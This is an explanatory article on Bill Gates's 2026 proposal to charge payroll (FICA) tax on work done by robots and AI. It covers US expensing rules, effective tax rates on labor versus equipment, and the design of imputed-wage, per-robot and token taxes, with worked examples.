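# Bill Gates's proposal that robots pay FICA taxes

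## What did Gates propose, and what are FICA taxes?

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has proposed that the United States charge the same payroll tax on a piece of work whether a person or a machine does it. The best-known version comes from the September 29, 2026 episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast. Gates told Klein that the government would "define a unit of labor", and that whether a human or a robot delivered it, "you are paying the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay". The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) quoted the remark at length, and other press reports followed on September 30 and October 1. FICA taxes are the payroll taxes that employees and employers pay under the Federal Insurance Contributions Act. They fund Social Security, which pays federal retirement, survivor and disability benefits, and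 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

Gates tied the tax to a broader claim about who should set the pace of automation. He said that just because an AI would be cheaper "doesn't mean society has to do that". TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) reports his fiscal argument that tax revenue falls as machines take jobs, the people who lose those jobs need support, and companies could pay the new tax out of what they save on wages.

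Gates proposed a principle rather than a bill. In that remark, he didn't give a tax rate, say who "you" referred to, or define the unit of labor. How much each omission matters depends on how FICA works today.

### How FICA works

FICA is a tax on wages. As TechSpot notes, an employee generally pays 6.2% of wages for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare, and the employer pays a matching amount. Each therefore pays 7.65%, for a total of 15.3%. The employer withholds the worker's share from each paycheck and sends it to the Internal Revenue Service with its own. FICA applies from the first dollar earned, while income tax has a standard deduction that exempts the first part of a person's earnings.

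When Gates first argued for a robot tax, in 2017, he used the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year. At current rates, FICA on a $50,000 wage comes to the following:

| | Worker pays | Employer pays | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security (6.2% each) | $3,100 | $3,100 | $6,200 |
| Medicare (1.45% each) | $725 | $725 | $1,450 |
| Total (7.65% each) | $3,825 | $3,825 | $7,650 |

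The employer spends $53,825 on this worker, before any health insurance or other benefits, and the worker keeps $46,175 before income tax.

FICA taxes take a smaller share of very high wages because Social Security tax applies only up to a yearly limit, the taxable maximum, which rises with average wages and is $184,500 for 2026. Medicare tax has no such limit. High earners also owe an additional Medicare tax of 0.9% on wages above $200,000 for a single person, or $250,000 for a married couple filing jointly, and employers do not match it. A single person who earns $300,000 in 2026 generates $32,478 in FICA taxes from employee and employer combined, or about 10.8% of the wage. Six people who earn $50,000 each generate $45,900 on the same total pay. If Congress copied FICA exactly for robots, a company that automated six clerical jobs would owe more than a company that automated one senior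 lawyer's job at the same total pay.

The Treasury credits the Social Security part of FICA taxes to the trust funds that pay retirement, survivor and disability benefits, and the Medicare part to the fund that pays for hospital care. A worker's taxed wages count toward that worker's own future benefits. A robot would not receive these benefits, so its owner would pay the tax without the element of insurance that FICA has for people.

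### What Gates left open

Read literally, the tax "that a human worker would pay" is the worker's own 7.65% share, or $3,825 on the $50,000 job. But the Treasury loses $7,650 when that job disappears, so a tax meant to replace the lost revenue would have to charge both the worker's and the employer's shares. The law already does this for self-employed people, who pay roughly both shares under a parallel statute because they have no employer to split the bill with. The News International describes the proposal as an "equivalent payroll tax" on companies, which fits the larger figure better, though Gates's wording is ambiguous.

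It is a little clearer who would pay. "You" most naturally means the business that uses the machine, and The News International reads it that way, but it could also mean the robot's manufacturer or the company that sells access to an AI model. It is also unclear whether the tax would apply only where a machine takes over a job that a person held. Both press accounts describe it in terms of replacement, but a rule that ignores who delivers the labor would also apply to a new warehouse that never employed anyone. It would have to, or new firms would have an advantage over old ones that had laid off workers.

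The unit of labor is the hardest gap to fill, because FICA is a percentage of a wage and a machine has no wage. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published a month before the Klein interview, Gates (2026) worried about a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. If each hour of that job were taxed at the full 15.3% of the worker's wage, the tax would be $3.06 and the robot would cost $13.06 an hour. If the tax applied to the robot's own cost instead, it would be $1.53 and the robot would cost $11.53. The worker costs the employer $21.53 an hour, including the employer's share of FICA.

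Under either definition, the robot remains far cheaper. Equal FICA treatment would raise money in this example, but it would probably not save the job. It could change an employer's decision only where the machine and the worker already cost nearly the same. Gates does not seem to expect more than that. He wrote in the essay that a tax would slow the move away from human labor "a little".

### From the 2017 interview to the letter to Congress

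The FICA remark is the third of four statements in which Gates has argued for using the tax system against rapid automation. His aim has stayed much the same over nearly ten years, but what he wants to tax has changed each time.

In *Bill Gates*, a February 2017 interview for the business news site Quartz, Delaney asked about a tax on installing a robot in a factory, with the money going to train displaced workers. Gates instead suggested taxing the robot's work. He said that a person who does $50,000 worth of factory work pays income tax and Social Security tax on that income, and that if a robot does the same thing, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". Because he included income tax, the 2017 version would charge more than FICA alone. A single worker with no children who earns $50,000 in 2026 and takes the standard deduction owes about $3,800 in federal income tax.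 Adding the employer and employee shares of FICA would make the yearly tax on the robot roughly $11,500. Morris (2017) emphasized the income tax in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, his Fortune report on the interview, and wrote that a robot's owners or makers would pay.

In 2017, Gates wanted the tax to help move workers freed up by automation into caring for the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. He saw an immense shortage of people for these jobs, which all call for human empathy. He told Delaney that government had to direct the move because much of the labor would need to help people with lower incomes, and business would not arrange that by itself. When Delaney asked whether such a tax would discourage innovation, Gates accepted that it might slow adoption "somewhat". The delay would give communities time to find out which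 transition programs worked. He also thought taxing automation was better than banning some kinds of it.

By the time of his August 26, 2026 essay, Gates was much more worried. In 2017 he had talked about warehouse work, driving and room cleaning, over a 20-year period. In the essay he put sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work among the first jobs that AI would affect, and he expected capable robots to start competing for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. He therefore proposed taxing AI tokens as well as robots. A token is a small piece of text or other data that an AI model processes, and AI companies commonly price their services by the token. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the idea of a "token tax" had already gained some traction, including on Wall Street.

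The essay based its case for the tax on the claim that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot at once. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that Gates did not want the tax to slow "purely beneficial" uses of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper. He wanted the revenue to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, and to reach workers who lose their jobs, people whose hours or wages fall, and communities where the losses are concentrated.

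Two of Gates's 2017 positions had shifted by then. He no longer treated taxes as an alternative to bans, since the essay also proposed "Human Reserved" work, which society would keep for people even though machines could do it. He was also less confident that displaced workers could move into care. He wrote that you cannot tell a 55-year-old who has spent their career in construction to work in an elder care facility and expect them to find it fulfilling. That weakens his original plan for the tax revenue, and it may explain why in 2026 he put more emphasis on slowing job losses and supporting people through them.

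Gates acknowledged that his proposal would be hard to enact. He said in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) that the tax change would be "greater than any in my lifetime" and that politics had never been so polarized during his lifetime.

The FICA version followed about five weeks later and differs from the token tax in the essay. A token tax is based on the computing that a company uses or buys. If a more efficient model does the same job with half the tokens at the same price per token, the company owes half the tax. Under the FICA version, the tax would depend on the work done, so the company would owe the same amount however efficient the model became. That is an advantage for a government worried about losing payroll tax revenue, but it requires measuring the work, whereas AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers.

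The FICA version is also hard to reconcile with two things Gates asked for in August, an exemption for beneficial uses and money for retraining. Hospitals and schools generally pay FICA on their staff, so equal treatment would mean taxing an AI system that does a nurse's or a teacher's work. Exempting that system would bring back the advantage for machines that Gates objects to. If the new revenue were FICA revenue, it would go to Social Security and Medicare, and none of it would pay for retraining unless Congress wrote a separate rule. A careful statute could probably solve both problems, but they suggest that Gates was offering Klein an illustration of fair treatment more than a finished replacement for the token tax.

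Gates's most formal appeal is his least specific on tax. On December 4, 2026, he suggested seven steps for the 120th Congress to take, beginning in January, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists the tax request under the fourth step, alongside better tracking of the job market and immediate retraining. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, describes it as a call to change tax laws to favor human employment over automation. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, describes it more softly, as a request that lawmakers consider such a change. Neither Fried nor Marsano mentions a robot tax, a token tax or FICA in connection with the letter.

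The wording matters because Congress could favor employment without taxing machines. For example, it could cut the payroll tax on wages or make companies deduct the cost of equipment more slowly. Fried writes that the letter gives more detail than the August essay on what the US government should do, and her summary supports this on AI safety testing and children's use of AI companions. On tax, however, Gates seems to have become less specific, moving from particular taxes in August and September to a general direction in December. He may have wanted to leave the choice of method to lawmakers, or he may have judged that a bipartisan agenda could not include a new tax. Nothing in the accounts by Fried and Marsano suggests that he has dropped the earlier proposals.

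| Date | What Gates would tax | What he wanted the tax to do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017, Quartz interview | A robot, at a level similar to the income and Social Security taxes of the worker it replaces | Slow adoption somewhat; pay for care and teaching jobs |
| August 26, 2026, essay | AI tokens and robots, sparing purely beneficial uses | Slow the move away from human labor a little; pay for retraining and a safety net |
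| September 29, 2026, Klein interview | A unit of labor, at the FICA tax a human worker would pay | Treat human and machine work alike; keep revenue coming in |
| December 4, 2026, letter to Congress | Not specified in Fried's or Marsano's account | Favor employment over automation |

### Gates's financial interests

Gates made his fortune in the industry he now wants to tax. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Microsoft among the large technology companies racing to help corporate customers adopt AI, which could replace many workers. In the August essay, Gates wrote that his views on AI are "not motivated by the potential to make money for myself". The A.V. Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) quoted that line with some sarcasm.

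The Gates Foundation Trust, which finances Bill Gates's foundation, sold its remaining 7.7 million Microsoft shares, worth roughly $3.2 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*. The trust's investments are separate from Gates's personal wealth, so the sale does not show what he owns in Microsoft or in other AI companies. He has pledged to give away virtually all of his wealth over two decades.

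A tax on tokens or machine labor would make AI products more expensive for the companies that buy them. Whatever the size of Gates's stake in Microsoft, an investor in the company would be more likely to lose than gain from such a tax.

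## Does US tax law make a machine cheaper than a worker?

US tax law favors machines over workers because the government takes a large share of a worker's pay and very little of the return on a machine. Gates gave a different reason in August, that employers pay payroll tax on a hire but can usually write off a robot at once. Both points are accurate, but employers can also write off wages right away, so the write-off by itself gives the robot no advantage.

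### How companies deduct the cost of equipment

A corporation pays federal income tax at 21% on its profit, which is its revenue minus its deductible costs. It deducts wages in the year it pays them. Equipment lasts for years, so for most of the income tax's history companies had to spread the deduction over a machine's official life, a method called depreciation. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) gives the example of a machine with an official life of ten years that a company buys in the middle of a year. Under the simplest schedule, the company deducts 5% of the price in the first year, 10% in each of the next nine years and the last 5% in the eleventh. Other schedules allow larger deductions in the early years.

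A delayed deduction is worth less than an immediate one because inflation erodes its value and the company can't use the money in the meantime. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports faster write-offs, calculates that a deduction spread over six years loses about 18% of its real value, assuming 3% inflation and a 3% discount rate. At a 21% tax rate, the delay costs the company about 3.8% of the machine's price.

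Expensing removes the delay by letting a company deduct the whole price in the first year. Congress let companies deduct an extra 30% of the price at once in 2002, raised that to 50% in 2003, and raised it to 100% for a little over a year from September 2010. The 2017 tax law brought back the 100% deduction for 2018 to 2022, and the percentage then began to fall. The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made the 100% deduction permanent for qualifying property that a company acquires after January 19, 2025.

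The rule covers off-the-shelf software and most equipment, including industrial robots. Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, notes that the largest companies can now expense any asset with an expected life of up to 20 years, and some with longer lives. The rule also covers much of what goes into a data center. The accounting firm BDO's guide, *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*, lists cooling systems, electrical systems and the hardware that runs AI.

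### Why the write-off alone doesn't favor the machine

A $50,000 job costs an employer $53,825 a year, including the employer's half of FICA, and the employer can deduct all of it. Suppose a machine that does the same work also costs $53,825 a year. The table compares the two for a profitable corporation. It also shows the machine under six-year depreciation, using the Tax Foundation's 18% figure.

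| | Worker | Machine, expensed | Machine, depreciated over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $53,825 | $53,825 | $53,825 |
| Value of the deduction at 21% | $11,300 | $11,300 | $9,300 |
| Cost after tax | $42,500 | $42,500 | $44,600 |

The machine costs the same as the worker under expensing and about $2,000 more under depreciation. Supporters of expensing stress this point. Muresianu (2026), in *How Expensing for Capital Investment Transforms Project Economics*, describes expensing as the end of a tax penalty on investment, and Michel, in *The “Windfall” Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*, rejects the idea that it is a loophole or special break. These supporters would be right, and Gates wrong, if only the employer's deductions mattered.

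Some employers get little or no immediate benefit from expensing. A nonprofit hospital pays no income tax on its ordinary activities, so the deduction saves it nothing. A start-up that is losing money has to carry the deduction forward to a profitable year. A company that rents AI by the token doesn't need expensing, because it deducts the fees as it pays them, just like wages. The write-off goes to the AI supplier that bought the chips, and the customer benefits only if the supplier lowers its prices.

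### Where the advantage comes from

For a single worker with no children, FICA and federal income tax together take about 21% of the $53,825 the employer spends. These taxes matter to the employer because it has to offer enough pay to make the job worth taking after tax.

The return on an expensed machine largely escapes corporate tax. If a company earns $100 in profit and spends it all on a machine that returns 10%, expensing means it owes no tax on the $100. It gets back $110, pays 21% of that in tax and keeps $86.90. If the company instead got no deduction but the machine's earnings were exempt, it would pay $21 in tax, invest the remaining $79 and get back the same $86.90. Batchelder and other tax specialists therefore treat expensing as equivalent to exempting the normal return on an investment, which is roughly the minimum that investors need to make the purchase worthwhile. A machine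 that earns much more than the normal return still generates corporate tax.

Shareholders may owe tax when profits reach them, but according to Batchelder, less than 30% of corporate income is taxed at that level, usually at lower rates than wages. Payroll tax, which supplies about a third of federal revenue, applies to labor income but not capital income.

Debt can turn this light tax into a subsidy. Suppose a profitable company can borrow at 6% to buy a $100,000 machine, and expects to earn $5,500 from it over a year and then resell it at the purchase price. Without taxes, the company would lose $500, because it would owe $106,000 and have $105,500. With expensing, it saves $21,000 in tax at the start and needs to borrow only $79,000. After a year it pays 21% tax on the $105,500 and keeps $83,345. It repays the loan with $4,740 in interest, but deducting that interest saves it about $995.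 The company gains roughly $600, instead of the $500 loss it would have had without taxes.

Batchelder writes that tax experts in both parties have long opposed combining expensing with deductible interest for this reason. Federal law limits how much interest large companies can deduct, so heavy borrowers may not get the full benefit. The combination still matters for AI because companies are borrowing to build data centers. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) argues that the subsidy encourages them to rely on debt and adds to financial risk.

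### How heavily the US taxed labor and machines from 2000 to 2018

Acemoglu and Manera of MIT and Restrepo of Boston University made the best-known attempt to compare taxes on labor with taxes on machines. They estimated effective tax rates, the share of the return on work or investment that goes to all taxes combined, after deductions.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the tax rate on labor by comparing what an employer spends on a worker with what the worker gets. They counted payroll tax at the full 15.3% and income tax at about 10%, the average for people below the top 5% of earners. They also counted a loss on benefits such as health insurance, because earlier research suggested that workers value each dollar an employer spends on these benefits at about 65 cents. The resulting rate was about 25.5%. It rises to 33.5% if it includes the public support, such as disability or unemployment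 payments, that people give up when they work.

For machines, they compared the return that a company must earn before tax with the return that its investors keep:

effective tax rate = (return before tax − return after tax) ÷ return before tax

If a machine has to earn 5% for investors to keep 4%, the effective tax rate is 20%. The economists calculated this rate separately for corporations and for businesses whose owners pay the tax on their own returns, and for purchases funded by debt and by shareholders. They averaged the results, weighted by how much each group invested. Because many corporations pay less than the official rate, the economists used the tax that corporations actually paid, which was 17.5% of profits in 2018.

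| Period | Labor | Equipment and software |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 25.5% | about 20% |
| 2010s, before the 2017 tax law | about 25.5% | about 10% |
| After the 2017 tax law | about 25.5% | about 5% |

More generous depreciation rules caused about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s, and lower taxes on corporate profits account for most of the rest. The gap Gates described is therefore real, but it was only about five percentage points in 2000.

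Eric Zwick, an economist who studies business taxes, questioned part of this measurement in a comment published with the paper. Expensing changes when a company takes a deduction but not the total deducted, so a company that deducts more today deducts less and pays more tax later. Zwick worried that the calculation did not fully count those later payments. He still considered it relatively uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital had fallen.

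### Estimates since the 2025 law

MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still gives the rates "today" as 25.5% for labor and 5% for equipment and software. Those numbers come from the 2020 paper and describe the law after 2017.

A newer set of estimates appears in the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment Under Current Law* (2025). The service, which advises Congress, used the same basic definition of an effective rate but started from the official 21% corporate rate. Its results for corporations under the 2025 law are lower still:

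| Asset | Average mix of funding | Shareholders' money only | Debt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Software | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health buildings | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

A negative tax rate is a subsidy, so a company that buys a robot entirely with borrowed money can break even on a lower return than its lenders receive. Comparing equipment with commercial buildings, most of which companies still have to depreciate over decades, shows how much of the low rate on equipment comes from expensing.

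Research and development has the lowest corporate rate, −47.2%, because companies get a tax credit on top of the immediate deduction. This helps firms that build AI, but much research spending pays researchers' salaries, so the low rate isn't only a subsidy for machines.

The Congressional Research Service did not estimate a matching rate for labor. FICA rates haven't changed since 2020, and the 2025 law kept the lower income tax rates from 2017, so 25.5% is probably still close to the rate for a typical worker. If so, the gap between the tax rates on labor and equipment is now about 22 percentage points.

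Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, reports that corporate tax payments are falling steeply while profits soar, largely because companies are writing off chips, data centers and power supplies. Batchelder estimates that expensing costs the government about $2 trillion more over ten years than a system closer to ordinary depreciation would. It is less clear how much AI construction depends on the tax break. Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) argue in a white paper that data centers don't need the incentives because demand is already overwhelming. If they are right, expensing in this sector costs the Treasury a great deal without adding much automation.

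### What a different tax system would do to jobs

An uneven tax system doesn't by itself prove that companies automate too much. Acemoglu and colleagues built a model to test whether they do. They ranked tasks from those that machines do best to those that people do best, and assumed that companies automate up to the point where a worker becomes cheaper. Around that point, the machine and the worker cost almost the same, so automating one more task saves the company very little, but the displaced worker may lose much more. Research on job loss finds lasting falls in earnings of 5% to 25%, and the economists used 15%.

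In the model, households were best off with tax rates of 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital, whereas the actual tax system taxes labor more heavily than capital. Switching from the rates of the 2010s to these rates, with total revenue unchanged, would raise employment by 4.02%, raise labor's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points from 56%, and reduce the share of tasks done by machines by 4.1%. A tax on automation alone, with other rates unchanged, would raise employment by 1.14% and labor's share by 1.93 points. All of these figures assume a starting tax of 10% on equipment and software, so they are not forecasts of what a reform would do in 2026.

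In the model, the tax cuts for capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01%, at a cost to the Treasury of $162,851 per job. Cutting taxes on labor by the same total amount would have added more than three times as many jobs.

These results depend heavily on how much people would cut their saving and investing if capital taxes rose. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that a 1% increase in the share of the return that investors keep raises the supply of capital by 0.65%, about the same as the response they assumed for labor. Zwick pointed to earlier research that put the response between 6% and 14%. Robert Hall, another economist at the conference where the paper was presented, said that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10%, the US rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that a single firm may be able to raise money very easily, but the total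 supply from savers responds much less.

The paper's own checks suggest that the direction of its finding is more reliable than the 4.02% estimate. The US system still appeared biased against labor with an assumed response of 1% instead of 0.65%. Allowing for problems in capital markets as large as those in the labor market cut the estimated gains in employment and well-being by about half.

Direct evidence on expensing is more favorable for jobs than the model. The paper cites a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato that compared US counties with more and less exposure to faster write-offs. In the more exposed counties, employment rose by 2% and investment by 3.3%, while wages did not change. Zwick added that Tuzel and Zhang found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Both studies cover equipment in general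 and predate current AI. They suggest that cheaper machines can add jobs overall while hurting the people whose tasks the machines take over.

### Does the comparison exaggerate the advantage?

Critics think that comparing a 25.5% tax on labor with a 3.3% tax on machinery overstates the advantage of machines. ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes technology and innovation, rejected a similar comparison in an MIT policy report that made the same case as the paper. It also warned that higher taxes on equipment would significantly lower wage growth.

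The 25.5% figure includes the whole 15.3% payroll tax without subtracting the value of the Social Security and Medicare benefits workers get in return. If workers valued those benefits at half of what they and their employers pay in, the effective tax rate on labor would fall to about 18%, still several times the rate on equipment.

The people who make robots also pay tax. If half of the $53,825 a company spends on a machine went to employing US workers at the manufacturer and its suppliers, the Treasury would recover about half of the $7,650 in lost FICA. It would recover much less if the company imported the robot. This is a good argument against applying FICA to a machine's full cost, because part of that cost was already subject to payroll tax. But it doesn't justify taxing the owner's return so lightly.

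Automation also raises profits, which are taxed. In Gates's example of a $20-an-hour worker and a $10-an-hour robot, the employer saves $11.53 an hour, including its share of FICA. At 21%, the corporate tax on that saving is $2.42. The worker's job had produced $3.06 in FICA and about $1.35 in federal income tax per hour of full-time work. The extra corporate tax would therefore replace a little over half of the lost revenue, though it would go to the general budget and not to Social Security or Medicare. If competition forced the company to pass the saving on to customers, it would owe no extra corporate tax.

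Many tax economists recommend expensing because it encourages investment. The Tax Foundation argues that under depreciation, companies pay tax on profits that don't exist, since they never recover the full real cost of what they bought. It also objects to treating recent automation as mostly bad for workers. In its critique of the 2020 paper, it gives the example of self-checkout machines, which it says may replace cashiers but free them to do other productive work.

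### How much difference the tax makes to an employer

The gap of 22 percentage points affects the price of a machine less than it might seem, because the rate applies only to the return. Most of the yearly cost of a robot is the value it loses as it ages.

Acemoglu and colleagues' figures imply that equipment loses about 15% of its value each year. If investors require a 4% return after tax, raising the effective tax rate on equipment from 3.3% to labor's 25.5% would increase a machine's yearly cost by about 6.5%, so Gates's $10-an-hour robot would cost roughly $10.65 an hour. For software, which loses value faster, the increase would be about 4.5%.

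Lowering the tax on the worker instead wouldn't close the gap either, because the gap comes from the robot's low price and has little to do with tax. If the government collected no FICA or income tax on the $20-an-hour job, and the employer got the entire benefit, the worker would still cost about $17 an hour.

Gates's claim, quoted by Pringle, that the tax system "nudges" employers toward machines is therefore correct if "nudges" means a small push. Like the FICA charge he proposes, that push can change an employer's choice only when the machine and the worker cost about the same, though there may be many such cases across the economy. In his example, the charge would be $1.53 or $3.06 an hour, much more than the 65 cents needed to bring the tax rate on the robot's return up to the rate on labor.

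## How would a payroll tax on machine work be calculated?

Congress couldn't extend FICA to machines simply by adding them to the list of taxpayers, because the law ties the tax to people and their pay. The Internal Revenue Code's *§ 3101. Rate of tax* places the worker's share "on the income of every individual". Tax Notes' *Sec. 3111 Rate of tax* applies the employer's share "with respect to having individuals in his employ". Both shares are percentages of wages, which the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 3121. Definitions* defines as "all remuneration for employment", where employment is roughly work that an employee does for an employer. When software takes over a job, no employee is paid for the work, so no FICA is due.

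The definition of wages already extends beyond the paycheck to include the cash value of many in-kind benefits and cash tips of $20 or more a month from customers. In both cases a person receives something the government can value, but a machine isn't paid, so Congress would have to invent an amount to tax.

To replace all the lost revenue, a company would have to pay both the worker's half of FICA and its own. Most economists think workers now bear much of the employer's half too, because employers offer lower wages to make up for it. A company can't offset the tax by paying its software less, so its owners, customers or suppliers would bear the cost instead.

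Since machines don't collect benefits, the tax would bring in money without creating new claims on Social Security. Congress could credit the payments to the workers the machines replaced, but FICA has no rule for that.

### A call center that replaces 100 agents

The bill depends heavily on the choice of tax base. Suppose a company runs a call center for other businesses, and its only employees are 100 agents, each paid $40,000 a year. It replaces all of them with AI. FICA on their $4 million payroll came to $612,000 a year, of which $496,000 went to Social Security and $116,000 to Medicare.

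The other figures are round assumptions, not market quotes:

| | With 100 agents | With AI, year one | With AI, year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls handled | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Sales | $6 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Wages | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
| Purchase of the AI system | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Tokens | $0 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Rent, phone lines and other purchases | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

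Each call uses 100,000 tokens, because the model processes its instructions and the conversation again for every reply. Tokens cost $10 per million in year one and $1 per million in year five. The system lasts five years. Sales halve because competitors adopt the same technology and cut their prices. One competitor opens in year five, buys the same system for the same price, handles the same number of calls and has never employed an agent.

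The agents cost the company $4,306,000 a year, including its half of FICA. The AI costs about $1.2 million in year one if the price of the system is spread over its life. Even with the full $612,000 tax, the AI would be far cheaper, so the example is about revenue and fairness between companies, not saving the 100 jobs.

### An imputed wage

The most literal way to copy FICA is to tax the wage a person would have earned. Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, is the best-known advocate of this idea. In *Taxing Robots?*, Oberson (2017) considered an income tax on an imputed salary from a robot's activities. In *The Taxation of Robots*, a collection by Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues (2019), he compared it to Switzerland's tax on homeowners, which treats the rent they save by living in their own house as income. Swiss voters agreed in 2025 to abolish that tax,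 which weakens the precedent.

Oberson's summary of his position, CDBF's *Taxing artificial intelligence*, adds that social security contributions could also apply to the hypothetical salary. That brings his proposal very close to Gates's. At FICA rates, the formula would be:

tax = 15.3% × number of workers replaced × their yearly pay

The government would need the company's old payroll records and evidence that the AI caused the layoffs. The call center would owe $612,000 in year one and, if the law raised the imputed wage by 3% a year, about $689,000 in year five.

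Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, thinks this approach would lead to endless disputes. In *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis* (2017), he imagines a farmer who replaces a harvester driver with a robot. The tax could be based on the driver's last salary, but the driver's pay would have changed over the years, and the farmer and the tax office could never agree on how. Congress could avoid most of those disputes by tying the imputed wage to a published index, as it does with the taxable maximum. The result would be predictable but inaccurate for many jobs, such as call center work, where AI might have pushed down wages in the meantime.

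Another of his objections, which is harder to answer, is that if a company has used machines for the work since it opened, they have no human predecessor whose salary could be the basis for the tax. In the example, the new rival would owe nothing, which gives it a 69-cent advantage on a call that sells for $3. The older company would be better off closing and reopening under a new name.

Under a related FICA rule, an employer that buys another's business and keeps its workers can count the wages the old owner paid them that year toward the taxable maximum. A similar rule could make the buyer of an automated call center take over its imputed wages. It would apply to sham closures, but not to a rival that really started from nothing.

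Congress could instead impute the wage to the work rather than to the departed worker. If 100 agents handle a million calls a year, the FICA on their wages comes to about 61 cents a call. A company would then owe 61 cents for every call its AI handled, whether or not it had ever employed anyone, so the rival and the older company would pay the same rate. The government would need to know how many calls each company's AI handled, what a typical agent earned and how many calls a typical agent could take.

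### A charge on each robot or on its price

A tax on the machine itself looks simpler. It could be a percentage of the purchase price or a flat yearly amount for each robot. Oberson suggests a lump sum as an easier alternative to the imputed salary, and also mentions taxing robots as objects, the way governments tax cars, boats and planes.

If the tax were 15.3% of the purchase price, the call center would pay $153,000 when it bought the $1 million system and nothing more until it needed a new one. Over five years, that is about 5% of the FICA the agents would have generated, even if their pay never rose. The new rival would pay the same amount on its own purchase. Either company could avoid the tax by renting the system, unless the law also taxed rental fees.

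A flat charge requires somebody to count the robots. Suppose each robot owed $6,120, the FICA on one agent's job. A company using a program that can hold 100 conversations at once would owe $6,120 if the program counted as one robot and $612,000 if it counted as 100. Companies that sell software would soon describe it as a single unit to keep their customers' tax low.

A tax on robots needs a legal definition of a robot. Oberson wants the definition to depend on a machine's autonomy, not its form. The CDBF summary describes autonomy as an ability to process, plan and act on its own, which covers both a robot arm and a chatbot. But autonomy is a poor measure of how many jobs a machine has displaced. Varoufakis points out that the harvester has replaced far more farm labor than the robot that drives it, yet under this definition the farmer would owe tax only on the robot.

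Other definitions have similar problems. In Durán-Cabré and colleagues' collection, the economists Daubanes and Yanni define robots as technologies that can do routine tasks, but acknowledge that this includes ordinary computers. Uwe Thuemmel, another economist in the collection, writes that any division of machinery into robots and non-robots will be somewhat arbitrary and will distort what companies buy. Bruegel (2021), a Brussels think tank, notes that plenty of labor-saving machinery has come into everyday use without causing mass unemployment, and that some of the jobs it replaced were underpaid and exploitative.

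Manufacturers could also hide a taxable robot inside an untaxed machine. Varoufakis expects them to build the robot driver into the harvester, so that nobody could tax the intelligent part separately. This would happen faster in call centers, where vendors could include the AI as a free feature of the phone system. He concludes that the state would have to drop the tax or extend it to all capital goods.

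A short list of taxable machines could still work for machines that are large, expensive and easy to recognize. Driverless trucks are a good candidate because owners already have to register trucks, but customer service software is not.

### A token tax

A token tax avoids the question of what a robot is by charging for AI use. It comes in two forms:

tax = fixed amount × number of tokens

tax = rate × spending on tokens

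In *Position*, Oxford engineers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer the percentage. They describe a surcharge that the AI company pays to the government on top of its normal bill. At a rate of 10%, $1 of tokens would generate 10 cents of tax.

A 15.3% tax on the call center's AI would raise $153,000 in year one, a quarter of the lost FICA revenue. In year five, it would raise only $15,300 from the same million calls, because tokens would be 90% cheaper. Replacing all the lost FICA revenue in year one would require a 61.2% rate, and even that would raise only $61,200 in year five.

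A fixed charge would bring in steadier revenue, but it would take a growing share of the price as tokens got cheaper. If Congress set it at $1.53 per million tokens, it would raise $153,000 every year. The tax would equal 15.3% of the price of a token in year one and 153% in year five. Real prices may fall much faster than in this example. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an observation that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, which would soon make any fixed charge either prohibitive or trivial. At that pace, a million tokens that cost $10 would cost 5 cents a year later, and a $1.53 tax would be about 30 times the price.

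The results of the paper's economic model also weigh against taxing tokens, but the model contains no tokens or token prices, so it doesn't test this problem. The results are more favorable to a tax on the revenue from AI models, at a suggested rate of about 3%, which would raise $30,000 in the first year of the call center example.

A token has no standard size, and different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so an AI company could cut its token tax by changing how its model splits text. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Representative Greg Casar says his bill responds to this by taxing tokens or AI revenue, whichever is higher. That would discourage companies from redefining tokens, but a fixed charge per token could still come to exceed the token's price.

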